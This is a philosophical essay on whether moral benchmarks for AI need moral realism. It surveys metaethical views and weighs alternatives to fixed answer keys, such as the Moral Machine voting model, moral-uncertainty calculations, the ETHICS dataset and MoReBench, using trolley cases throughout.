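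In Footbridge, error theory implies that "You ought to push" and "You ought not to push" are both false. Researchers could put both in an answer key, but a program that printed "false" after every moral sentence would get full marks. Permission causes more trouble because an act is normally permitted if it is not wrong. If nothing is wrong, pushing is permitted, and so is everything else. That looks like a moral claim, the kind of claim error theorists reject. Berker (2019) notes in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* that philosophers still disagree about how to state the theory so as to avoid this problem.

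Berker argues that Mackie never held this view. In Mackie's chapter, he counts 46 denials that there are *objective* values and none that there are moral ones. Mackie then spent half the book defending a partly consequentialist, partly deontological normative theory. Gilbert Harman joked that this was like proving that God does not exist and then asking whether he is wise and loving. Berker's explanation is that Mackie believed in moral values but thought they depended on our concerns. Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, also reads Mackie as accepting that some moral claims are true.

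Mackie allowed that evaluations can be true relative to an agreed standard, as when judges grade apples or award prizes at sheepdog trials. A judge can be mistaken about which dog did best under the rules, even if there is no objective requirement to use those rules. Researchers could likewise test answers to Footbridge against a standard once they had agreed on one. Mackie thought we have to choose such a standard by asking which guides to conduct we want people to adopt. He did not recommend the utilitarian calculus, which he called "a myth, and not, I think, a helpful one".

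### Emotivism

A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), denied that moral judgements make claims. *Ayer's Ethical Theory* (2010) summarises his best-known example. Someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole it, and the word "wrongly" expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would. The judgement is therefore neither true nor false. Course notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) contrast this view with Mackie's, noting that if we mean only to express emotions, we can't be making an error.

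On Ayer's view, "Pushing the man is wrong" expresses disapproval of the act and is neither true nor false, so a benchmark cannot label it correct or incorrect. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that an ideal benchmark would measure only agreement with people's attitudes. But emotivism gives no reason to choose the majority's attitudes. An emotivist who would push the man, and who discovers that most philosophers would not, has learned only about their attitudes. If she decides that machines should follow the majority, she is expressing a further attitude, deference, which other emotivists may not share.

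Ayer left room for a conditional test. He observed that people who argue about morality usually argue about the facts, and thought they can do so usefully only if they presuppose some common system of values. People who all want as few deaths as possible can check whether a machine has correctly calculated that pushing achieves this. But they could not establish a utility calculus by defining "right" as "producing the most happiness", because, Ayer argued, someone can say without contradiction that it is sometimes wrong to do what would produce the most happiness.

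If moral judgements express feelings, as emotivism holds, a machine without feelings that prints "pushing is wrong" is only imitating a moral judgement. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) proposes a definition of an AI system having its own ethics that requires reasoning, intention and reflection but deliberately leaves out feelings. Ayer's account would also require feelings, and a trolley test could not detect whether the machine had them.

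### Quasi-realism and norm-expressivism

In 1965 Peter Geach pressed an objection that emotivists found hard to answer. Consider this argument:

1. Pushing the man is wrong.
2. If pushing the man is wrong, building a machine to push him is wrong.
3. So building a machine to push him is wrong.

The argument is clearly valid. But someone can accept line 2 while approving of pushing, so the words "pushing the man is wrong" do not express disapproval there. If they express disapproval in line 1, their meaning seems to change between the two lines, and line 3 no longer follows.

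In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Simon Blackburn tried to show that someone who thinks moral judgments express attitudes can still justifiably talk about moral truth, a project he called quasi-realism. This is easier on a deflationary view of truth, which a quarter of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favoured. On that view, "It is true that pushing is wrong" adds nothing to "Pushing is wrong", so anyone prepared to say that pushing is wrong can also say that this is true, and can mark a machine that disagrees as mistaken.

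A quasi-realist's answer key would not have to match popular opinion. Blackburn disapproved of kicking dogs, and disapproved just as much when he imagined a society that enjoyed it. He thought the dog's pain made it wrong, not our disapproval. A quasi-realist can likewise say that pushing the man would be wrong even if everybody approved. She means this as an ordinary moral claim, and if she makes it, she can't use a survey as the answer key.

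Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), held that moral judgements express acceptance of norms. To call an act wrong is, roughly, to accept norms under which the agent should feel guilty about it and others should be angry. He also offered an answer to Geach. Let *w* be a complete description of the facts and *n* a complete set of norms, which classifies every act as forbidden, optional or required. Whether "The man's weight will stop the trolley" holds depends only on *w*, while whether "Pushing the man is wrong" holds depends on the pair (*w*, *n*). An argument is valid if no pair makes all its premises hold and its conclusion fail. Geach's argument is valid because line 3 holds at every pair where lines 1 and 2 hold.

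With the same apparatus, researchers can test whether a machine's answers are consistent before they choose any norms. The footbridge case stipulates the facts, so *w* is fixed. Pushing is required if *n* is a utility calculus and forbidden if *n* contains a constraint against using people, so researchers cannot say which answer is correct without choosing *n*. But a machine that accepts lines 1 and 2 and rejects line 3 has made a mistake whatever *n* is, because no pair of *w* and *n* is consistent with all three answers.

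Choosing *n* would not complete the work either. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluations of moral reasoning in AI, observes that researchers lack shared data on what each normative theory endorses. Benchmarks therefore represent the same theory differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

### Relativism

Harman, in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), compared "wrong" to "large". A large mouse is a small animal, because whether something is large depends on what it is being compared with. Harman thought that judgements about what someone ought to do similarly depend on an implicit agreement, in which each member of a group intends to act in certain ways on the understanding that the others intend to as well. Such a judgement can be plainly true relative to an agreement.

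He used this to explain why we think harming people is worse than failing to help them. Everyone would benefit from an agreement not to harm one another. But the rich and strong would do most of the helping and receive the least help, so they would resist a strong duty to give aid. The likely compromise is a strict duty not to harm and a weaker one to help, which resembles Foot's ranking. For people who share that agreement, pushing the man is wrong. Foot's ranking would then be the outcome of a bargain, and a society that had bargained differently could truthfully say that pushing is right.

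The answer key would therefore have to name a group. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that researchers could perhaps benchmark social conventions, but note that these are highly relative. The Moral Machine would still be a poor source of evidence about a group's conventions. A visitor who clicks on the outcome she prefers has not formed an intention to act in concert with anyone, and 60 per cent of a country might prefer an outcome without any mutual understanding about it. A researcher would learn more about the country's conventions by observing what people there blame each other for.

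Harman also limited which agents these judgements apply to. He imagined visitors from outer space who care nothing for human life. We might call them enemies and fight them, but he thought it would be odd to say that they *ought* not to harm us, because they are not party to our agreement and our reasons do not motivate them. A machine could be in the same position. It might then be a mistake to say that the machine ought not to push the man, but we could still say that its engineers ought not to have built it.

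### Constructivism

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard held that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for answering them. Similarly, a fair lottery has no winner until the draw selects one. Some realists think instead that certain procedures are correct because they lead us to moral truths that were already there.

Korsgaard's own procedure is to reflect on what acting for reasons commits you to. A signalwoman has reasons to watch the line because she values being a signalwoman. She could give up that role, but she would still need some conception of herself that provides her with reasons. Korsgaard argues that she must therefore value the humanity that gives her this need, and that consistency requires her to value it in others. If the argument succeeds, the same answers are correct for every agent, and pushing is forbidden under most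 readings of Kant's ban on using people merely as means.

In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), Sharon Street agrees that moral truth depends on the standpoint of an agent, but doubts that the idea of agency alone implies any particular values. She starts from the values an agent already has and asks what follows from them, given the non-moral facts. Suppose Nora cares above all about saving as many people as possible, while Omar cares above all about never laying hands on an innocent person. If they stand on the same bridge, then on Street's view Nora ought to push the man and Omar ought not to. Either could still be wrong, as Nora would be if she refused because she had misjudged the man's weight.

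A test based on Street's view would need a separate answer key for each agent. Researchers would also have to decide whose standpoint a machine's answers should express, since the machine might have no values of its own, or values that nobody wants it to act on. LaCroix and Luccioni's list of alternatives to realism omits constructivism, although 21 per cent of the 1,024 philosophers who answered PhilPapers' more detailed question favoured it. Expressivism drew 11 per cent and error theory 5 per cent.

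### Ideal observers

Roderick Firth proposed in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) that an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with moral approval. An ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine everything vividly, has no personal stake, feels no love or hatred for particular people, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

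Philosophers disagree about how to classify this theory. Firth called it objectivist, because an act could be right even if nobody existed to approve of it. But many philosophers group it with subjectivist views because it defines rightness in terms of reactions. If moral realism requires truths independent of everyone's attitudes, whether the theory is realist depends on whether "everyone" includes hypothetical people.

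Firth's theory gives human responses a real part in determining the right answer, but only after a great deal of correction. To react to Footbridge as an ideal observer would, a respondent would have to:

- know how each of the six people's lives would go and what else would follow from either choice, including the distant effects that Greaves thinks nobody can foresee;
- imagine the deaths of the five workmen on the track as vividly as the death of the man at the railing;
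- set aside any thought that she might one day be the person on the bridge;
- react in the same way if one of the six were her brother; and
- give the same answer whichever case she read first.

Raw survey data fall well short of this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people's ratings depend on the order of the cases and apparently on physical contact. Pollsters can make a sample more representative by giving more weight to under-represented groups, but this doesn't correct answers that are hasty, partial or misinformed.

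Even perfect correction might not produce an answer. Firth's definition requires all ideal observers to react in the same way. Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two people could satisfy all the conditions and still react differently, since the conditions do not remove every difference in upbringing or temperament. If 90 of 100 ideal observers disapproved of pushing and 10 approved, pushing would be neither right nor wrong on Firth's definition. Someone could redefine "right" as what most ideal observers would approve of, but they would need a reason to care about the majority.

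### Whether an answer key needs moral realism

Step 3 of LaCroix and Luccioni's argument is therefore too strong. Harman, Korsgaard, Street and quasi-realists all accept moral truths of a kind. R. M. Hare was an anti-realist, and his archangel chooses as a utilitarian would. A utility calculus could therefore be the correct normative theory in an anti-realist's sense of "correct".

Hare imagined one world with values built into its fabric and another in which those values had been annihilated. People in both worlds go on caring about the same things, and he could see no difference between the two. If he was right, researchers in both worlds would write the same answer keys and machines would get the same scores. Mackie replied that the worlds do differ, because only the first contains something that "backs up and validates" some of people's concerns. Someone in that world could acquire a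 new moral concern by finding something out, whereas in the second world she would have to develop a new feeling.

This difference matters most when two groups of researchers produce rival answer keys. If there are objective values, at least one group is mistaken, and further inquiry might correct the mistake. Without objective values, both groups might know all the facts, reason perfectly and still disagree about Footbridge. A quasi-realist in one group could still call the other group's answers false, but would have no further facts to show them.

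Realism alone does not supply an answer key either, because researchers also assume access to the moral facts, as LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge. Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that this access would be hard to explain. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and if it did so without regard to the moral facts, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. A realist can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who perceived the facts, but Street thinks it is simpler to suppose that people who valued their children's survival left more descendants. Realists have offered replies, but if she is right and moral facts nevertheless exist, Footbridge could have a true answer that we have no means of learning.

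An answer key requires a standard that makes some answers correct and a way to find out what that standard implies. Most anti-realist views supply a standard, but very few of them equate it with what a survey would find people approve of. On most of these views, pushing the man would not become right just because everyone came to approve of it.

| View | Would the right answer to Footbridge change? |
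|---|---|
| Error theory, on the usual reading | No, because there was none |
| Ayer's emotivism | No, because there was none |
| Quasi-realism | Not for that reason alone |
| Harman's relativism | Yes, if the group's agreement changed too |
| Korsgaard's constructivism | No |
| Street's constructivism | Only for agents whose basic values had changed |
| Firth's ideal observer | Not unless ideal observers would react differently |

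### Social acceptability and unicorns

In his 2022 paper, LaCroix imagined an anti-realist who argues that if there are no objective facts about ethics, the best anyone can do is maximise social acceptability, so survey data such as the Moral Machine's are the right tool. LaCroix answered that this is "true, but it is also beside the point", because many researchers believe they are measuring ethics when they are measuring opinion.

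His complaint about those researchers is fair, but he concedes too much. The absence of objective values would not make popular opinion the next best thing. Mackie, who denied that objective values exist, warned that even universal agreement in valuing something would not make the value objective: "intersubjectivity is not objectivity". A quasi-realist will hold that popular opinion can be wrong. The Moral Machine also measured acceptability only by asking visitors to compare two outcomes. A visitor who thinks it more acceptable for a car to swerve may still find it acceptable for the car to stay on course, just as a voter can accept a government she did not vote for.

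LaCroix and Luccioni reject a defence of moral benchmarks that compares wrong acts to unicorns. According to this defence, researchers can train a vision system to tell unicorns from horses and zebras even though unicorns do not exist, so they could perhaps train a machine to recognise wrong acts even if nothing is really wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni call the analogy faulty because the labels in the unicorn dataset describe illustrations, which are real. They add that people can have accurate data about fictional things only when they broadly agree about them, for instance about what counts as a unicorn. If there are no moral facts, data can be accurate about preferences, values or conventions, but not about morality.

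The remark about agreement helps the defence more than it harms it. People broadly agree that it is wrong to kill someone for fun, and they could label descriptions of such killings as consistently as they label pictures of unicorns. A machine that learned the labels would have learned what counts as wrong by a shared standard. The analogy fails for trolley cases because even philosophers are divided over whether to push the man, so people could not label these cases consistently.

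A high score would also lead buyers to believe different things in the two cases. Nobody who buys software that recognises unicorns will conclude that unicorns exist, but a company that advertises its car as ethical invites customers to believe that the car does what it really ought to do. LaCroix and Luccioni worry that such a company would gain trust it has not earned.

### Testing values instead of ethics

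LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers ask how well a system is aligned with a specified set of values instead of whether it is ethical. They borrow a framework from economics in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. Misalignment can arise because the agent's objective differs from what the principal wants, or because one of them knows something the other does not. They write that values are "unambiguously relative", so anyone who tests for alignment has to specify which values they are testing for and whose values those are.

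This would make reports of test results more honest. "The system agreed with 83 per cent of the answers given by a sample of Norwegian adults" can be true whatever the correct metaethical theory is. A customer can also see that the sample excludes people from other countries and that the Norwegians' answers might be mistaken.

It would also expose choices that now go unmentioned, because values of some kind get into machine-learning systems even when nobody states them. LaCroix and Luccioni cite a study by Birhane and colleagues of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers, which found that performance was a value in 87 per cent of them and that 79 per cent had authors with ties to corporations.

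But "value" is ambiguous. Berker distinguishes what someone in fact values, as in "American values include hard work and apple pie", from what is *to be* valued. What people in fact value obviously varies from one person to another. Realists and anti-realists disagree about whether everything that is to be valued varies in the same way. If LaCroix and Luccioni mean the first, their claim is true, but it does not settle which values a machine should have. If they mean the second, they have taken a side on metaethics, which the change of vocabulary was supposed to avoid.

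They know that someone has to determine which values are appropriate, and they criticise AI researchers for neglecting this. But "appropriate" is a normative word. To say that a car ought to follow its passenger's values, or everyone's values equally, is to make a moral claim, and all the earlier questions arise again. A realist will look for a fact that makes the claim true, Harman will ask what the group has agreed to, and an error theorist will deny that any set of values is the appropriate one. Holding a vote does not avoid the choice, since somebody has to decide who may vote and on what.

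The proposal therefore moves the problem from choosing the correct answers to choosing the principal. Suppose a railway installs a robot on a footbridge and wants as few of its employees as possible to die. A runaway trolley threatens five of them, and the only other person on the bridge is a heavy man who doesn't work for the railway. A robot that pushes him onto the track to stop the trolley is perfectly aligned with the railway's values, and a carefully designed test would confirm it. The man's values would not count in the test, because he is not the robot's principal.

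## Testing without a settled theory

The man on the railway footbridge had no say in the robot's values. One way to include him is to let everybody vote on what machines should do in a dilemma. Utilitarians and Kantians can vote together, so nobody has to settle beforehand which is right.

### Human responses as votes

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They accepted that ethicists had not agreed on principles that a programmer could write down, and argued that a car could act on people's opinions instead. Their data were 18.3 million choices between two accidents, made by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine. The method has four steps:

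1. **Collect choices.** Describe each outcome by 23 numbers, which record how many people or animals of each type are involved, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
2. **Model each voter.** Estimate how much weight the voter gives to each of the 23 features. An outcome's score for that voter is the sum of its features multiplied by the weights. The further one outcome's score is above another's, the more likely the voter is to choose it.
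3. **Average.** Take the mean of all the voters' weights.
4. **Decide.** When the car faces a dilemma, score the available outcomes with the mean weights and choose the highest.

Millions of votes would take too long to count in an emergency, so the averaging happens in advance. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that most common voting rules accept the same outcome as a winner once there is a single averaged model. They intended the car to use the method only if every technical way out had failed and the law did not settle the matter.

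On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a slower vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two outcomes, and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. This shows that averaging loses little, but not that the car's choices were right, or even that they matched what the voters would have chosen, because nobody knew how 1.3 million people would vote on a new dilemma. Each visitor had made about 14 choices, which is not many for estimating 23 weights. In simulations with only ten weights, models built from 30 choices per voter picked the true winner 84.3 per cent of the time.

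Averaging also raises a question about fairness, which *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* examines for a population with a majority group and a minority group. In an invented example, six of ten voters spare passengers in 69 per cent of their choices, while the other four spare pedestrians in 98 per cent of theirs. The model gives each of the six a weight of 0.5 in favour of passengers and each of the four a weight of −2. The mean is −0.5, so the car spares the pedestrians, although most voters lean the other way. Averaging gives firm opinions more influence than hesitant ones, so a voter can gain influence by answering with more certainty than she feels.

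A group's majority judgements can also contradict each other, which Snoswell and colleagues raise as a problem for using a group's judgements as ground truth. Suppose three people agree that pushing the man off the footbridge is right only if it is true both that his body would stop the trolley and that killing one person to save five is justified.

| Voter | Would his body stop it? | Is killing one to save five justified? | Is it right to push? |
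|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| David | Yes | No | No |
| Emil | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. A machine that copied the majority on every question would give a combination of answers that no voter gives.

### From what people prefer to what a car ought to do

LaCroix objects on the Blog of the APA that using the Moral Machine in this way appears to derive an "ought" from an "is". David Hume observed in the 18th century that writers on morality often move from statements about how things are to statements about how they ought to be without explaining the step. For example, "Most people prefer that cars spare the young" does not imply "Cars ought to spare the young" unless we add that cars ought to do what most people prefer.

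With that premise the argument is valid, so Hume's point does not refute voting, but it does show that the method relies on a normative claim its users have to defend. They could say that the majority is likely to be right, or that it is entitled to decide even if it is wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues say only that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that they never directly equate credible decisions with ethical ones.

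The philosopher Hubert Etienne rejects the whole approach. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Rigley, 2022) reports his argument that the Moral Machine's voters were unusually tech-savvy, that nobody can be sure their clicks reflected what they thought most ethical, and that they reacted to the pictures without reasoning about them. In his words, "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". He adds that people settle ethical questions by arguing, not by voting, and that they have a right to their own opinions.

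Some of these complaints apply to the Moral Machine but not to voting in general. Noothigattu and some of his colleagues also worked on a system for a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the subject well, and many answered up to 100 questions. Etienne's point about reasoning still applies to them if they never had to explain their answers to one another.

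Defenders of voting can reply that a vote is supposed to make a decision legitimate, not to discover a moral truth. VentureBeat's *Moral Machine is learning how we want self-driving cars to kill* reports that Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, said at a conference in Toulouse that "these decisions cannot be left to the car makers" and that people must have a voice. A bad law passed by a fair parliamentary vote still has an authority that a company's private decision lacks. If a community is entitled to decide how cars behave on its roads, a high score would certify that the car does what the community decided.

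This reply works only if the vote is of a kind that confers authority. Voters in an election know they are choosing for everybody, can listen to arguments beforehand and can change their minds at the next election. Visitors to the Moral Machine, by contrast, were playing a game on a website that most of the people a car might hit have never seen. And even if a majority voted in a fair election that cars should run over poor people to spare rich ones, few would think the vote had made it acceptable.

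In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out that people can refuse to use a machine if they disapprove of its ethics, which is a practical reason to care about public opinion. If self-driving cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers, a car that makes a few wrong choices in rare dilemmas but sells well could save more lives than a car with perfect ethics that nobody buys. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to find out what the public will accept, although this doesn't make the public right about the dilemmas.

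Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair want policymakers to consult both moral theory and public opinion, a proposal Hölzer (2025) discusses in *Enter Technico*. One of their cases is a modern version of Footbridge. An empty self-driving car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a tiny car with one passenger into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair think doing so is impermissible, although they accept that no explanation of such verdicts has convinced many philosophers. If a survey found that the public disagreed with them, they would need a rule for deciding which view to follow. That rule would also be a normative claim, and neither the theory nor the survey alone could supply it.

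### What people in 42 countries agree on

The result of a vote can also depend on who votes. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 70,000 people's answers to Switch, Loop and Footbridge. They added the three cases to the Moral Machine website in ten languages. Participants saw the cases in random order, each with the question "What should the man in blue do?"

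On average across countries, 81 per cent of respondents chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Awad and colleagues infer that this order comes from basic mental processes people share rather than from local customs.

Support varied a good deal, especially in Footbridge. Participants in the United States were much more willing to sacrifice someone than participants in China or Japan. Awad and colleagues linked this variation to relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can replace old friends with new ones. Across the 23 countries for which they had figures, willingness to sacrifice rose with relational mobility (r = 0.67 in Switch and 0.64 in Footbridge), and the link remained after they controlled for wealth, religiosity and individualism. They suggest that people distrust those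 who endorse such sacrifices, so holding that opinion is riskier where friends are hard to replace.

People everywhere find it easier to accept a death in Switch than in Footbridge, but to mark a machine's answers, researchers also need to know whether pushing is right. On average, 51 per cent approve of pushing, and approval differs so much between countries that a machine following national votes would push in some and not in others. If voting makes a decision legitimate, that variation is no stranger than driving on the left in Japan and on the right in China. But at least some of the electorates must be wrong if voting is supposed to reveal what is right for everyone.

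The figures for each country also describe volunteers, not citizens in general. Of the about 20,000 participants who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. A test could instead use the judgements of professional philosophers, 22 per cent of whom endorsed pushing in the footbridge case in the 2020 PhilPapers survey.

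### Human responses as evidence

Researchers who want to treat a majority's answer as probably *true* can appeal to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose that an odd number n of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, and the voters' errors are independent of one another. The probability that the majority is right is then

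P = Σₖ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people from n. If p is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as more people vote. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each is right 55 per cent of the time | Majority right if each is right 45 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
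| 1 | 55 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 3 | 57 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 101 | 84 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 1,001 | 99.9 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

Etienne's remark about uninformed beliefs is therefore too sweeping. The majority of a thousand people can be almost infallible even if each person is right only slightly more than half the time. But if each is right slightly less than half the time, the majority is almost certain to be wrong, and the theorem gives no way to tell which kind of people are voting.

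The votes alone do not show whether people judge such cases better than chance. Suppose that 55 people say that pushing the man is wrong and 46 say that it is right. If each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being correct, this result is about six times as likely if pushing is wrong as if it is right. If each has a 45 per cent chance, the result is about six times as likely if pushing is right. Someone who knows only the result has no reason to prefer one interpretation to the other, so she needs some prior reason to think that the voters are more reliable than chance.

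In medicine, we could test doctors' reliability by checking their diagnoses against biopsies. In ethics, researchers could test voters on cases that nobody disputes, such as killing for fun. Most voters would do very well, but we would learn little about how reliably they judge Footbridge, because a person can judge easy cases well and hard ones poorly.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and others that combining many people's views may remove "idiosyncratic moral mistakes". This is true of mistakes that differ from person to person, but not of mistakes that people share. Suppose there is a one in five chance that an irrelevant dislike of physical contact leads every voter to the wrong answer about Footbridge, and that otherwise each voter is right 69 per cent of the time. Each voter is then right about 55 per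 cent of the time overall, but the majority cannot be right more than 80 per cent of the time, however many people vote, because one time in five they are all wrong.

The 70,000 answers in the 42-country study may provide much less evidence than 70,000 independent opinions would. If basic mental processes explain why people across countries find Footbridge harder to accept than Switch, those processes could be a shared insight or a shared bias, and we would see the same order either way. If people in some societies reject sacrifice because their neighbours would distrust them, their answers partly reflect what they expect others to think.

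### Acting on several theories at once

Instead of counting people, a designer could count theories. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Someone who does not know which normative theory is correct can still have more confidence in some theories than in others. Her credence in a theory is the probability she gives it. The choiceworthiness of an act, according to a theory, is how strongly that theory supports or opposes it. When the theories' assessments are comparable, she should choose the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

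EC(a) = Σᵢ cᵢ × CWᵢ(a)

Here cᵢ is her credence in theory *i*, and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of act *a* according to that theory. The formula treats uncertainty about ethics the way a utilitarian treats uncertainty about whether the trolley will stop.

Suppose that in Footbridge she gives utilitarianism a credence of 0.4 and a duty-based theory a credence of 0.6. Standing still counts as zero under both. Utilitarianism gives pushing a value of 4, for the four extra lives it saves, and the duty-based theory gives it a value of −k. The expected choiceworthiness of pushing is then

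0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × k = 1.6 − 0.6k

so she should push if k is less than about 2.67 and stand still if it is more.

Neither theory supplies k, the exchange rate between the wrong of pushing the man and the good that utilitarians count. The duty-based theory implies that pushing him is wrong, perhaps very wrong, but not how much good would outweigh that wrong. Utilitarianism has no exchange rate because it includes no such wrong. The answer to Footbridge therefore depends on a number that someone has to bring in from outside both theories.

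MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss this difficulty at length, and they use methods modelled on voting for theories that we cannot compare directly. A simple one gives each theory the same total difference between its best and worst options, which here sets k at 4, so pushing loses by 2.4 to 1.6. But when there are only two options, the theory with more credence always wins, even if a million people are on the track. If the differences are left as they are, a theory with very little credence can decide the outcome. A person who gives only 1 per cent credence to a theory that treats killing as infinitely bad must never push anybody.

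The researcher also has to set the credences. She might base them on the share of philosophers who accept each theory, but she would then be holding a vote among philosophers. Similarly, Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* observes that attempts to align machines with human values tend to handle moral uncertainty by combining different people's views, often without making this explicit.

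If someone specified the credences and the exchange rate, trolley cases would have computable answers again. If k is 10 and the credences are the same as before, the machine should refuse to push one person to save five, but should push if at least 17 people are on the track, since 0.4 × 16 is more than 0.6 × 10. It would behave like a threshold deontologist, although neither of the theories it started with contains a threshold. A perfect score would show that the machine had balanced the theories as its designers chose, but its answer in a particular case could still be wrong according to whichever theory is true.

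Some philosophers also deny that moral uncertainty should affect what we do. In their view, a person who is unsure whether pushing is murder ought to do what the true theory requires, even if she does not know what that is. Anyone who builds an answer key from expected choiceworthiness has to reject this view, so the method still requires a normative commitment, though to a rule for combining theories rather than to a single theory.

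### Cases on which the theories agree

Another approach avoids exchange rates. If one of several theories is correct, and all of them give the same verdict on a case, then that verdict is correct. Researchers could use such verdicts as an answer key before anyone had determined which theory is true. Requiring this agreement is weaker than the requirement in LaCroix's footnote, and it gives sound reason to think some moral tests are possible now.

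Trolley cases can test a machine without a settled ethical theory if they are changed so that rival theories agree on the answer. If nobody is on the side track in Switch, utilitarians and their opponents agree that the bystander should turn the trolley. If the man's body would not stop the trolley in Footbridge, they agree that nobody should push him. Getting either case wrong therefore reveals a serious fault in the machine, since neither side would defend its answer.

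Passing the test is less informative, because a utilitarian machine and a machine that would never push anyone both give the right answers to these two cases. The machines differ over the original Footbridge, but the theories disagree there too, so the test has no agreed answer to score against. Using only cases where the theories agree provides an answer key, but it excludes the cases that would distinguish the theories, which are the ones that made trolley problems interesting.

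Researchers must also decide which theories have to agree. Taurek denied that the numbers count, and an egoist might not care whether the trolley hits anyone. If every proposed theory must agree, few verdicts will pass the test. If researchers leave some theories out, they need grounds, although dismissing egoism takes less evidence than choosing between Kant and Bentham.

The ETHICS dataset, an early benchmark for language models from 2020, mostly followed this policy. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues collected more than 130,000 short examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. They aimed for cases on which people would largely agree, and used labels from crowd workers. In the part on utilitarianism, a system must judge which of two everyday situations is more pleasant for the person in it. Utilitarians need to know this, but a Kantian could also answer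 every question correctly. A high score would show that a system can recognise well-being, but not whether it would kill one person to increase the well-being of others.

A more recent study seemed to find agreement among philosophers. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) gave short stories about driving to 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a parent is rushing a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The parent is either caring or abusive, either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor accident. Each participant read one of the eight resulting versions and rated the parent's action from 1 to 10. A second story, about taking a cat to an animal hospital, had the same structure.

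Character, conduct and outcome all affected the ratings. Acts that obeyed the traffic rules scored 2.7 points higher on average than acts that broke them. Pflanzer and colleagues had expected virtue ethicists to give more weight to character, deontologists to conduct and utilitarians to outcomes, but they found no significant difference between the groups. One of the researchers said the groups "all reached the same conclusions" in NC State's press release on the study, *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*

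The evidence is too weak to support this. The study's failure to detect a difference doesn't establish agreement, because it had little chance of detecting one. Only 37 participants counted as deontologists, so on average fewer than five of them read each version of a story. The cat story explained so little of the variation in ratings that the team left it out of their later analysis.

The groups were also not clearly distinct. Pflanzer and colleagues sorted participants by how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements typical of each theory. The 159 people they classified as virtue ethicists agreed more strongly with the utilitarian statements than the utilitarians did (5.93 against 5.53), and more strongly with the deontological statements than the deontologists did (5.47 against 5.15). Most participants apparently thought that all three things matter, so it is not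 surprising that they used all three in their ratings.

Even a larger study with better groups might find that philosophers agree about yellow lights. That would help someone test a car's everyday driving, where nearly all of its decisions occur, but it would not help with Footbridge. *Goodness behind a wheel*, which uses the same model of moral judgement, notes that the theories give different weights to character, conduct and outcome, which can lead to different verdicts when the three conflict.

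### Assessing reasons instead of verdicts

If philosophers can disagree about a case and still recognise each other's arguments as good, testers could mark the arguments and ignore the verdicts. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, attempts this for language models. Its 1,000 scenarios range from whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked to whether a research program should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. For each scenario, one of 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote a rubric listing at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and another expert reviewed the rubric.

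The experts gave each item a weight from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical merit. The items cover whether the model identifies the relevant considerations, explains how they bear on one another, sets out its reasoning clearly, helps the user act, and avoids harmful or illegal advice. Another language model then decides which items the answer satisfies.

Chiu and colleagues checked whether the rubrics favour one conclusion. For 30 of the scenarios, some experts wrote good arguments for one of the two possible actions and others wrote good arguments for the other. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. An evaluator can therefore use this kind of rubric to mark an argument about Footbridge without an answer key on whether to push.

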